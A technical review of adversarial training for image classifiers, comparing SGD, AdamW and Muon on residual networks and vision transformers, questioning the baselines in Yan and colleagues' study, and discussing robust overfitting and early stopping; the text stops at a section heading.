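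The largest of these leads depend heavily on how Yan and colleagues picked the best checkpoint. They chose it by ℓ∞ accuracy on a small validation set, whatever attack the network had trained on. With ℓ1 training on WideResNet-34-10, this rule selected an SGD checkpoint with 47.59% clean accuracy and 33.27% ℓ1 accuracy, because its ℓ∞ accuracy was 2.6 points higher than the final network's. The final network had 83.90% clean accuracy and 51.04% ℓ1 accuracy. Comparing final networks instead cuts Muon's ℓ1 lead from 20 points to 7 on WideResNet-34-10 and from 22 points to 5.5 on WideResNet-34-20. Its ℓ2 lead on WideResNet-34-10 falls from 14 points to 6.

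In mixed training on WideResNet-34-10, union robustness hides differences that favour SGD. Muon leads by 0.15 points on this measure, or 15 of the 10,000 test images, but the SGD network is almost five points better on clean images, under ℓ2 attacks and under ℓ1 attacks. Muon is 0.7 points better under ℓ∞, which is the hardest of the three attacks and so largely determines the union score. The lead is more convincing on WideResNet-34-20, where Muon is ahead on clean images and under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and only half a point behind under ℓ1.

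### How strong is the SGD baseline?

The ℓ∞ rows can be compared with the earlier results of Pang and colleagues, who trained almost the same networks with SGD against the same threat model. PreActResNet-18 differs from ResNet-18 only in the order of operations inside each block.

| Network | SGD, Pang and colleagues | SGD, Yan and colleagues | Muon, Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 | 48.51 | 45.81 | 43.86 |
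| WideResNet-34-10 | 52.19 | 44.11 | 46.71 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 53.26 | 41.12 | 46.58 |

Yan and colleagues' SGD baseline is lower than the older SGD results by 2.7 points on the small network, 8 points on WideResNet-34-10 and 12 points on WideResNet-34-20. Muon's scores are also lower than the older SGD results on all three networks, by 4.7 to 6.7 points.

Robust accuracy usually rises with network size in adversarial training, as it does in the older results, but it falls in Yan and colleagues' SGD runs. Muon's lead over SGD appears and grows as SGD's robust accuracy falls, so much of the lead probably comes from SGD runs that went badly on the wide networks.

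The results for AdamW show the same pattern. On the small network, SGD leads AdamW by 6.2 points under ℓ∞ attack, close to the 6.1 points that Pang and colleagues found on ResNet-18. On WideResNet-34-10 the lead shrinks to 1.6 points, compared with 6.4 in the older study, and on WideResNet-34-20 AdamW is ahead.

The difference in test attacks cannot explain the gap. Yan and colleagues' SGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 scored 46.53% under 100-step PGD, while the older network scored 56.60% under ten steps. Longer attacks lower such scores only a little. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, for example, lost about one point when they increased the attack from 10 to 1,000 steps.

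Other groups did about as well with SGD as Pang and colleagues. Wu, Xia and Wang's baseline for WideResNet-34-10 reached 52.60% under AutoAttack. Du and colleagues got 50.01% on an eighth of the test set, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. They cut the learning rate at epoch 60 and used the network from epoch 61, so high scores do not require the very late cut that Pang and colleagues used.

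The results on the small network, PreActResNet-18, can also be compared with the multi-norm results of Croce and Hein, whose training method Yan and colleagues adopted. Yan and colleagues' SGD results are 2 to 6.5 points lower for all four kinds of training. Their SGD baseline on this network is therefore a little weak too, though much closer to published results than their baselines on the wide networks. It is also the one baseline that Muon does not beat.

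### What differs between the recipes

The two SGD recipes share a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They differ in the following settings:

| Setting | Pang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Epochs | 110 | 100 |
| Tenfold cuts in the learning rate | epochs 100 and 105 | about epochs 33 and 67 |
| Attack in training | ten-step PGD | ten-step APGD |
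| Checkpoint kept | best under ten-step PGD | best ℓ∞ accuracy on a small validation set |

Both studies keep the best checkpoint instead of the last, so early stopping does not explain the difference. Using a small validation set could lead to a slightly worse checkpoint being selected, but this is unlikely to account for eight points after ℓ∞ training, where the selection rule matches the test.

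The learning rate of 1.0 is the most suspicious entry. Pang and colleagues list the settings of 21 published adversarial training methods, whose initial learning rates range from 0.01 to 0.3.

The higher learning rate also strengthens SGD's weight decay. At a learning rate of 1.0 with momentum, the decay would shrink the weights by 0.5% per step, or 86% over an epoch if no gradient updates offset it. That is ten times the rate in the recipe of Pang and colleagues. Muon's decay bypasses the momentum and stays at 0.05% per step, the same as for SGD in that recipe. The settings that Yan and colleagues list therefore give Muon a normal amount of decay but SGD far too much. On DS-Net, a decay only 40% above the best value reduced performance by 4.5 points.

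This explanation is uncertain, because the listed learning rate cannot be right for AdamW and may not be right for SGD either. Yan and colleagues report no learning-rate search on CIFAR-10 for any of the three optimisers. Muon may also have performed below its best, and a tuned Muon could still beat a tuned SGD. A fair test would tune learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser and repeat the best settings with several random seeds. With a spread between runs as small as 0.1 points, even a half-point lead would be detectable.

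In Yan and colleagues' set-up, SAM also recovered some of the lost robustness, doing almost as well as Muon on WideResNet-34-10 with ℓ∞ training.

### Other attacks on the same networks

Yan and colleagues also compare their ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-34-10 with published defences under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores for their own three networks are the same as the default ones.

Muon comes first in that comparison, but the competing methods are old. The published defences include the original adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, at 44.04%, and two methods that need less computation, FastAT and FreeAT, at 43.21% and 41.47%. FastAT attacks each image with a single step, and FreeAT uses one gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update. When Pang and colleagues retrained both on WideResNet-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, FastAT reached 44.06% after 15 epochs and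 FreeAT reached 45.66% after 24. Training with a single-step attack and well-chosen settings therefore matched the ten-step SGD baseline of Yan and colleagues.

They then ran 100-step PGD and a 100-step version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises the gap between a wrong class's score and the right one's. On the ℓ∞-trained networks, both attacks were weaker than the default evaluation, leaving ℓ∞ accuracy 1.3 to 4 points higher, although the paper describes them as stronger tests.

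| ℓ∞-trained network | SGD, PGD | SGD, Carlini–Wagner | Muon, PGD | Muon, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 48.07 | 48.11 | 47.03 | 45.66 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.53 | 46.35 | 49.41 | 48.80 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 45.13 | 43.08 | 49.71 | 48.56 |

SGD is again ahead of Muon on the small network and behind it on the wide ones. The ranking is therefore not specific to one attack, though a fair ranking still depends on the training recipe.

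A few entries elsewhere in these results look wrong. Of the final PreActResNet-18 networks trained with AdamW, one scores 8 points lower under 100-step PGD than under the default ℓ∞ attack, and another scores 23 points higher. Such large differences in opposite directions suggest a mistake in the evaluation or in copying the numbers.

The last test used transferred attacks, in which the attacker has no access to the network under test. Yan and colleagues made adversarial images using an ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18, which correctly classified only 2.34% of the ℓ∞ attacks made against it, and tested the two WideResNets on these images. Networks trained with Muon usually scored highest, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence of resistance to realistic attackers.

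But the scores on transferred PGD images mostly track clean accuracy. After ℓ∞ training, all six wide networks scored between 3.3 and 3.9 points below their clean accuracy. Muon's WideResNet-34-10 scored 79.83% and SGD's 76.38%, a gap of 3.45 points, compared with a 3.14-point gap in clean accuracy. The attacks from an undefended network barely lowered the accuracy of these classifiers, whichever optimiser trained them. On the network with mixed training, Muon has the lowest clean accuracy of the three and also the lowest score on transferred images.

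### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained only ResNet-50, using the mix of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and tested it on 2,000 validation images. The table gives results for the best checkpoints.

| Optimiser | Initial learning rate | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.0 | 56.02 | 22.22 | 37.30 | 23.63 | 20.17 |
| Muon | 0.0001 | 48.44 | 19.04 | 31.45 | 18.12 | 16.21 |
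| AdamW | 0.0001 | 42.43 | 7.62 | 17.87 | 2.88 | 2.49 |

SGD is best in every column, and it leads Muon in union robustness by about four points, or 80 of the 2,000 test images. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test images. There is only one run per optimiser, so it is unknown how much the lead would vary between training runs.

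Yan and colleagues suggest that on large datasets Muon is more sensitive to the learning rate, gradual warm-up and weight decay, and needs more tuning, so they do not take this result as proof that it fails at scale. The learning rates support their explanation. Muon's step has nearly the same size whatever the gradient, so a switch of dataset hardly explains a fall in its rate from 1.0 on CIFAR-10 to 0.0001 on ImageNet.

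Changing the optimiser again changes the strength of weight decay as a side effect. If Yan and colleagues kept the coefficient of 0.0005 from CIFAR-10, Muon's and AdamW's decay would shrink the weights by less than 2% in the first third of training, while SGD's would remove 0.5% at every step. The runs would therefore differ by several orders of magnitude in the strength of regularisation, as well as in how the optimiser turns a gradient into an update.

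In Zhong and colleagues' tuned runs of ordinary training on the same architecture, SGD and Muon ended 0.3 points apart in clean accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the gap was 7.6 points, which suggests that poor tuning accounts for part of Muon's deficit.

The printed training budget is ε₂ = 2 for both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. This is presumably a misprint, since an ℓ∞ budget of 2 would exceed the full range of a pixel. Without the real budgets, the scores cannot be compared with those of other robust ImageNet models.

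### What the most robust networks use

The networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 rankings are also convolutional, and the best-documented of them used SGD. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained large WideResNets with TRADES on up to 300 million synthetic images, using SGD with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record.

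They took the overall recipe from earlier work and searched over the learning rate and batch size, so they chose SGD more by custom than by comparing optimisers. They settled on learning rates of 0.3 for batches of 1,024 images and 0.1 or 0.2 for batches of 2,048. Under the linear scaling rule, the highest of these corresponds to about 0.04 for batches of 128, roughly one twenty-fifth of the 1.0 that Yan and colleagues list. The training data and schedule differ, so this conversion is rough, but it adds to the case that 1.0 was too high for SGD.

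The best results have changed little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the newest of which dated from 2024. The most robust was a WideResNet-94-16 modified with MeanSparse, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. MeanSparse alters a network's internal activations after adversarial training, so this result does not show how the choice of outer optimiser affects robustness.

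The 98 leaderboard models had an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, almost seven points above Muon's best ℓ∞ score of 46.71%. Many of them used larger networks or extra training data, which Yan and colleagues did not, so the older SGD runs on the same architectures are a fairer comparison. Muon scored lower than those runs as well.

Some of the strongest convolutional networks on ImageNet are trained with AdamW. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests robust classifiers including ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with 197.8 million weights whose design borrows from vision transformers. After 300 epochs of AdamW with a smoothly falling learning rate and strong data augmentation, it kept 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images, and 78.8% on clean ones. A ResNet-101 in the same study was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule. The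 two networks also differ in architecture and augmentation, so these results do not show which optimiser is better.

The ConvNeXt-L results show that AdamW can produce highly robust convolutional networks, despite its 2.49% union robustness on ResNet-50. The poor AdamW results on older residual networks come from short schedules with a small learning rate and, in at least some cases, almost no weight decay. It is an open question whether SGD would do as well as AdamW on ConvNeXt-L if it were tuned as carefully.

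As of December 2026, the paper by Yan and colleagues appears to be the only published study of adversarial training with Muon, and no independent group has repeated its experiments. Its results on convolutional networks come from single runs, and Muon outperforms SGD in them only where the SGD baseline is 8 to 12 points below what others have achieved.

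## Results on vision transformers

In ordinary training, practitioners usually use AdamW for vision transformers and SGD for residual networks. But when Yan and colleagues adversarially trained vision transformers, SGD usually gave the most robust network, Muon came a few points behind, and networks trained with AdamW hardly learned at all. Other groups have trained robust transformers with AdamW, so its failure here probably comes more from the training recipe than from the update rule.

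### What changes for the optimiser

A vision transformer is a stack of blocks, each with the same two parts. The first part, attention, uses three weight matrices to turn each patch's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot products of a patch's query with every patch's key are scores, which a softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The patch's new vector is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares and then multiplied by a fourth matrix. The second part, a small fully connected network called the MLP, uses two more matrices to process each patch separately.

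The standard ViT-B has 12 blocks and uses vectors of 768 numbers, so the six weight matrices in each block together hold 84.9 million of the network's 85.7 million weights. Muon can update this 99% of the network directly, without the reshaping that convolutions need. For this reason, *Muon in Vision Transformers* (Southworth, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes transformers as a natural setting for Muon.

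Transformers also use normalisation differently from convolutional networks. Batch normalisation cancels the overall scale of the weights in the convolution directly before it. A transformer's layer normalisation rescales each patch's vector before it enters attention or the MLP, so it does not cancel the scale of the matrices that follow. This matters especially for the query and key matrices, because their scale affects the attention scores. Two patches with scores of 1 and 0 receive 0.73 and 0.27 of the attention. If the query matrix grows tenfold, the scores become 10 and 0 and the shares become 0.99995 and 0.00005. The shares are then less than a thousandth as sensitive to small changes in the scores. Large early updates could leave attention stuck in this state.

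A transformer starts with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, and must even learn where each patch lies. It therefore tends to need more data, pretraining or heavier augmentation (random changes to the training images).

### SGD, AdamW and Muon on ViT-B and ViT-L

Yan and colleagues trained both networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The table gives results at the best checkpoint, measured as robust accuracy against the attack used in training, or as union robustness for the ℓ∞ + ℓ1 mix.

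| Network | Attacks in training | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ℓ∞ | 30.97 | 12.12 | 30.36 |
| | ℓ1 | 45.27 | 15.94 | 40.93 |
| | ℓ2 | 40.32 | 13.95 | 41.01 |
| | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | 29.62 | 12.02 | 27.03 |
| ViT-L | ℓ∞ | 34.26 | 12.85 | 31.79 |
| | ℓ1 | 18.58 | 14.83 | 39.80 |
| | ℓ2 | 55.32 | 16.63 | 48.68 |
| | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | 32.50 | 11.23 | 28.18 |

Muon beats AdamW in every row, by 15 to 32 points. SGD beats Muon in six rows, by 0.6 to 6.6 points.

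One of Muon's two wins over SGD comes from the choice of checkpoint. After ℓ2 training on ViT-B, the SGD checkpoint selected by ℓ∞ accuracy had 57.08% clean accuracy. The final SGD network had 76.50% clean accuracy and 52.99% ℓ2 accuracy, ten points more than Muon's final network.

Muon's other win reflects a real failure of SGD. After ℓ1 training on ViT-L, the selected SGD network had 24.68% clean accuracy and 9.22% union robustness, the latter slightly below random guessing among ten classes. Muon reached 58.00% and 21.13%. Even the final SGD network had only 40.60% clean accuracy, whereas SGD reached 77.03% on the same architecture when trained with ℓ2 attacks. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether SGD generally fails at ℓ1 training on ViT-L or failed only in this run.

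In their introduction, Yan and colleagues rank Muon behind SGD and ahead of AdamW on transformers, which matches the table. Some of their other statements are too favourable to Muon. They call it "clearly beneficial" on ViT-B, which is true only relative to AdamW. They also say that Muon has the most consistent ℓ∞ robustness of the three optimisers, but SGD has higher ℓ∞ accuracy than Muon in five of the eight pairs of runs. Muon is more consistent in the sense that its lowest ℓ∞ score is 17.66%, against 9.22% for SGD. SGD's lowest score comes from its failed ViT-L run, which contradicts their claim that SGD, like Muon, is stable.

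All the vision transformer scores are low. In the same study, PreActResNet-18 reached 45.81% ℓ∞ accuracy with SGD, despite having about an eighth of ViT-B's weights. Patch size may be one reason. The weight counts that Yan and colleagues report, 85.7 and 303.1 million, match the standard designs with 16-pixel patches on 32×32 images, whereas 4-pixel patches would give 85.2 and 302.4 million. If the patches were 16 pixels wide, each image had only four, so attention had very few patches to relate.

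### AdamW with other recipes

The AdamW networks also failed to learn ordinary classification, with clean accuracy between 17% and 27% at the best checkpoint. On ViT-L, Yan and colleagues tried to stabilise AdamW by lowering its learning rate to 0.00005 and raising its weight decay to 0.02, but training still failed.

Mo and colleagues had much more success with AdamW. They compared it with SGD on networks pretrained on clean ImageNet images, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and two learning-rate schedules, one that cuts the rate in steps and a cyclic one that varies it gradually. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which has ten ImageNet classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

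| Optimiser and schedule | ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | ViT-B, Imagenette | Swin-B, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, steps | 49.06 | 46.89 | 67.00 | 74.60 |
| SGD, cyclic | 48.91 | 45.46 | 66.60 | 74.40 |
| AdamW, steps | 46.76 | 10.00 | 59.40 | 10.00 |
| AdamW, cyclic | 46.16 | 45.20 | 66.80 | 72.40 |

When each optimiser uses its better schedule, AdamW trails SGD by 0.2 to 2.3 points. Mo and colleagues call SGD "necessary" for adversarial training of transformers, but this gap supports only a modest preference for it. On Swin-B, AdamW falls to random guessing with step cuts but trains normally with the cyclic schedule, so the collapse depends on the combination of optimiser and schedule.

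The comparison is also fairer on weight decay than the earlier ones on convolutional networks. AdamW's learning rate of 0.0005 and decay coefficient of 0.3 shrink the weights by 0.015% per step, while SGD's settings, with the usual momentum of 0.9, shrink them by about 0.01%. However, Mo and colleagues give only one initial learning rate for each optimiser.

Results on ImageNet support the same conclusion. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) compares the usual AdamW recipe for transformers with a lighter one. The usual recipe has heavy augmentation and a weight decay of 0.05. The light recipe uses only crops, flips and colour changes, raises the weight decay to 0.5, and increases the attack budget gradually over the first ten epochs. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255. XCiT is a transformer whose attention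 works across channels instead of patches, and PoolFormer replaces attention with simple averaging.

| Network | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70 | 41.78 |
| DeiT-S | 32.70 | 37.90 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08 | 34.72 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08 | 44.44 |

ConvNeXt-T is convolutional, yet with AdamW it collapsed under one recipe and became one of the more robust small networks under the other. No single setting suits every network. PoolFormer, for example, collapsed with a weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues kept 0.05.

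### Why Muon might survive where AdamW fails

Gradient spikes offer a possible explanation. Without clipping, Mo and colleagues saw gradients explode at the very start of adversarial training on ViT-B, and Yan and colleagues report no clipping. Suppose a weight's gradient is normally 0.01 and jumps once to 100. The update rules respond very differently:

- Momentum SGD moves the weight by a total of 1,000 times the learning rate over the following steps.
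- AdamW limits the move, but V, its average of squared gradients, jumps from 0.0001 to 10. Ordinary gradients then move the weight by only 0.3% of the usual amount. V needs about 11,500 steps to recover, which is 29 epochs on CIFAR-10.
- Muon's step keeps its fixed size, and after about 65 steps the spike's share of the momentum is no larger than that of the ordinary gradients.

Under this explanation, networks trained with AdamW stop learning for a large part of training, while those trained with Muon recover within one epoch. This fits the results, but no experiment has tested it. Rerunning AdamW with gradient clipping would be a simple check.

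### A recipe in which SGD fails

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite ranking of SGD. They used TRADES to train a ViT-B with 2-pixel patches for 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. With the Lion optimiser, the network reached 94.35% clean accuracy and 71.31% under AutoAttack. With SGD, clean accuracy was 75.06%, and they marked the AutoAttack result as a failure.

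The choice of optimiser made almost no difference on a convolutional WideResNet-28-10, which scored 67.42% with Lion and 67.31% with SGD. Lion's updates resemble Adam's, so its success is further evidence that such updates can train robust transformers.

The SGD run on the transformer was not a fair test, however. Wu and colleagues took its learning rate from a recipe for WideResNets and mention no gradient clipping. SGD also failed for Mo and colleagues when they left out clipping. By contrast, when Lion was unstable on the WideResNet, Wu and colleagues halved its learning rate and doubled its weight decay. They also give the TRADES coefficient β, which sets the weight on robustness, as 0.3 for the SGD run and 3 for the Lion run. If 0.3 is not a misprint, the SGD run gave robustness a tenth of the weight.

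The table below compares ViT-B across the CIFAR-10 studies at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The decay column gives how much the weights shrink per step at the initial or peak learning rate, with momentum of 0.9 for SGD. The patch size for Yan and colleagues is inferred from their weight count.

| Study | Optimiser | Starting point and data | Patch | Decay per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
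| Yan and colleagues | SGD | CIFAR-10, no pretraining reported | 16 | 0.0005% | 30.97 |
| | Muon | same | 16 | 0.00005% | 30.36 |
| | AdamW | same | 16 | 0.00005% | 12.12 |
| Mo and colleagues | SGD | ImageNet pretraining, then CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.01% | 49.06 |
| | AdamW | same | 4 | 0.015% | 46.76 |
| Wu and colleagues | Lion | CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images | 2 | 0.005% | 71.31 |

Robustness is 18 points higher for SGD and almost 35 points higher for AdamW with the recipe of Mo and colleagues than with that of Yan and colleagues. This shrinks SGD's lead over AdamW from 19 points to 2.3. SGD and Muon differ by only 0.6 points. Yan and colleagues measured robustness with APGD and the other two groups used AutoAttack, but the choice of attack cannot explain the large differences between the first two recipes.

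### The parts of a working recipe

Without pretraining, the ViT-B trained by Mo and colleagues reached only about 30% robust accuracy on its training images, so it was underfitting. Pretraining on clean ImageNet images raised its AutoAttack accuracy by about 16 points. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with more than ten times as many images gave no further gain.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) separated the effect of the starting point from that of extra data by pretraining ViT-S on the same ImageNet images they later used for adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 31.8% to 39.1%. Starting from weights that already classify clean images therefore makes the adversarial problem easier to optimise.

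More training data also improves robustness. On CIFAR-10, Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 from scratch and reached 39.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Synthetic images raised this to 47.88%, and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 56.14%. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.85% with real CIFAR-10 images alone to 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Their larger ViT-L, trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, close to the 75.28% of the best convolutional network on the RobustBench leaderboard.

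Weaker attacks early in training can improve a run that would otherwise go badly. Mo and colleagues randomly removed the attention part of the gradient that the attack uses, with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 over the first epochs. On ConViT-B, a transformer with a mild initial preference for nearby patches, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 34.21% to 49.16% without changing the optimiser. On ViT-B, which already trained well, it added only 0.6 points. Debenedetti and colleagues gained only 0.66 points on XCiT-S12 by gradually increasing the attack's perturbation budget. They also successfully trained a DeiT-S with heavy augmentation, a setup that had collapsed for another group. They think their longer learning-rate warm-up, ten epochs instead of five, made the difference.

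The evidence on weight decay is mixed. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 added 3 points on XCiT-S12, but Singh and colleagues saw no effect when they varied it around their default. They gained more by replacing the step that cuts the image into patches with a convolutional stem, four small convolution layers that shrink the image gradually. With clean pretraining, heavy augmentation and 300 epochs, ViT-S reached 48.1% with the stem and 44.0% without it.

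The stem could also reduce the effect of the optimiser. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made ordinary training less sensitive to the choice of optimiser. Their own experiments measure how the stem affects robustness, but not whether it narrows the gap between optimisers.

The training recipe also affects the strength of the inner attack. Debenedetti and colleagues compared the loss that PGD reaches in a few steps with the loss it reaches in 200. The two were close for XCiT-S12 trained with the light recipe. For the same network trained with heavy augmentation and low weight decay, the few-step loss was well below the 200-step loss, so training on few-step attacks gave that network weaker adversarial examples. The choice of optimiser could affect robustness in the same way, but Yan and colleagues did not measure this.

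### Muon's gains depend on augmentation

Southworth and colleagues found that in ordinary training, Muon's lead over AdamW on ViT-B depends heavily on the recipe. They trained for 15,000 steps with batches of 512 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on Pl@ntNet-300K, a set of plant photographs with few images of many species.

The experiments switched two parts of the training recipe on and off. "Mixing" covers Mixup, which blends two images and their labels; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes. "Distortion" covers RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, and random erasing. The table gives clean validation accuracy.

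| Recipe | ImageNet-100, AdamW | ImageNet-100, Muon | Pl@ntNet, AdamW | Pl@ntNet, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and distortion | 66.18 | 81.20 | 63.58 | 80.39 |
| Mixing only | 67.00 | 78.78 | 69.00 | 79.43 |
| Distortion only | 65.20 | 74.50 | 71.04 | 76.23 |
| Neither | 59.48 | 68.18 | 66.70 | 73.93 |

Muon outperforms AdamW in every comparison, and its lead on ImageNet-100 grows from 8.7 points without distortion or mixing to 15 points with both. On Pl@ntNet, adding mixing to distortion raises Muon's accuracy by about 4 points but lowers AdamW's by more than 7. Without distortion, mixing improves accuracy with both optimisers.

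Southworth and colleagues explain the pattern through the singular values of the gradients. Each example adds a matrix δxᵀ to a layer's gradient, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal from later layers. When Mixup blends two images, the gradient also contains products of one image's error signal with the other's input. The gradient can then spread over more directions, and Muon gives each a similar weight.

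Their measurements are consistent with this. Late in Muon training without mixing or distortion, the gradients of the second MLP matrix in deep blocks concentrated in a few directions, at about the time accuracy stalled. With the full recipe, the same share of the gradient's squared size was spread over 10 to 16 times as many directions. Under the full recipe, the optimisers differed most in the query, key and value matrices, where Muon's gradients used up to 64 times as many directions as AdamW's. These are correlations, since no experiment changed only the spread of the gradient.

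They also offer a simple linear model. With squared loss, the gradient is EΣ, where E is the error in the weights and Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. If E is the identity and Σ = diag(4, 1), the gradient is also diag(4, 1), so gradient descent removes the first error four times as fast as the second. Muon replaces the gradient with the identity, which is E itself, and removes both errors at the same rate. Augmentation that changes Σ then cannot slow Muon down. This requires errors of equal size in all directions, which is a reasonable assumption only early in training. An adversarial attack also changes the inputs, but its effect depends on the current weights, which this model does not cover.

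Muon's large leads may partly reflect faster training, since 15,000 steps on ImageNet-100 are only about 60 epochs. Southworth and colleagues also pretrained ViT-B on the full ImageNet to reconstruct hidden patches, then fine-tuned it to classify. Accuracy was 81.49% with Muon in both phases and 81.23% with AdamW in both. Muon led AdamW by 0.7 points in Zhong and colleagues' tuned 300-epoch runs on ViT-S.

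Muon's advantage was also much smaller on Xception, a convolutional network in which Southworth and colleagues applied Muon only to the 1×1 convolutions. Muon beat AdamW by 0.6 points with the full recipe but trailed it by 0.6 points with the weak one, despite reaching 3.3 points higher training accuracy. Muon can therefore overfit more than AdamW when augmentation is light.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that light augmentation works best for robust transformers trained from scratch, but Muon's lead in ordinary training is smallest with light augmentation. Mo and colleagues found that Mixup and CutMix made a pretrained ViT-B more robust, while RandAugment made it less so. Mixup and CutMix are also the part of the training recipe that helps Muon most. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation from the first epoch because they started from pretrained weights. The most promising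 setting for Muon is therefore a pretrained transformer trained with Mixup and CutMix, but the one direct study of Muon does not report using pretraining or mixing.

### Which conditions have been tested

To show that an optimiser's effect depends on some condition, an experiment has to vary both the optimiser and the condition. In adversarial training on transformers, Mo and colleagues did this for the learning-rate schedule and the dataset, and Wu and colleagues did it for architecture. Yan and colleagues did it for network size and the training attack, with one run for each combination. All of these comparisons show that the gap between optimisers can change, but only those by Yan and colleagues include Muon.

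The evidence that augmentation and the convolutional stem interact with the optimiser comes from ordinary, not adversarial, training. It is only plausible that pretraining, data volume, patch size, gradient clipping and weight decay change the ranking of optimisers. Each clearly affects robustness or stability, but the experiments that varied them kept the optimiser fixed. Mo and colleagues found a much smaller gap between SGD and AdamW than Yan and colleagues did, but their training recipes differ in nearly all of these respects, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of them.

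Comparisons between Muon and AdamW also do not show whether Muon can beat SGD, the strongest optimiser in most of the adversarial runs. A test would add Muon to the setup of Mo and colleagues (pretrained weights, 4-pixel patches, clipping and mixing) and tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for all three optimisers.

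## Training length, robust overfitting and cost

Most of the comparisons so far used the best checkpoint, the saved network with the highest robust accuracy during training. Comparing the networks at the end of training can reverse the order of the optimisers. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on PreActResNet-18, SGD beats Muon by 1 to 2 points at the best checkpoint in all four kinds of training, but Muon leads by 2 to 4 points in all four at the last checkpoint.

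### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a different pattern in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

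The table gives their results as robust accuracy. "Best" is the highest value on the test images at any epoch, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm | Best | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| | ℓ2 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| | ℓ2 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
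| | ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

The drop also depends on the attack budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a much milder drop on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets.

Rice and colleagues found that networks trained with smoother learning-rate schedules still overfitted, and that their best robust accuracy was lower than that of networks trained with abrupt cuts to the learning rate. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy at both the best and the final checkpoint, but the gap between the two checkpoints remained.

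The outer optimiser can affect the size of the drop. Models trained with Dabouei and colleagues' ENGM lost less accuracy late in training than those trained with momentum SGD. Newer remedies keep the update rule and instead change the training data, flatten the loss or, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), give the attack a different objective.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps a network from earlier in training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout training and kept the network with the highest robust accuracy on them. For a PreActResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, 0.2 points below the best network of the whole run. None of the other remedies they tried did better without early stopping. Semi-supervised training, which adds unlabelled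 images, ended at 52.9% on average, cutout at 51.2%, Mixup at 50.9% and a tuned ℓ2 penalty on the weights at 44.8%.

A training method can appear better than another because its network was saved at a better point in training. The published TRADES result, 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, came from a network saved soon after the first learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early on the same architecture, it reached 57.7% under the same attack. A comparison of optimisers can mislead in the same way if one reaches its peak robustness sooner than another.

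### Best and last checkpoints with each optimiser

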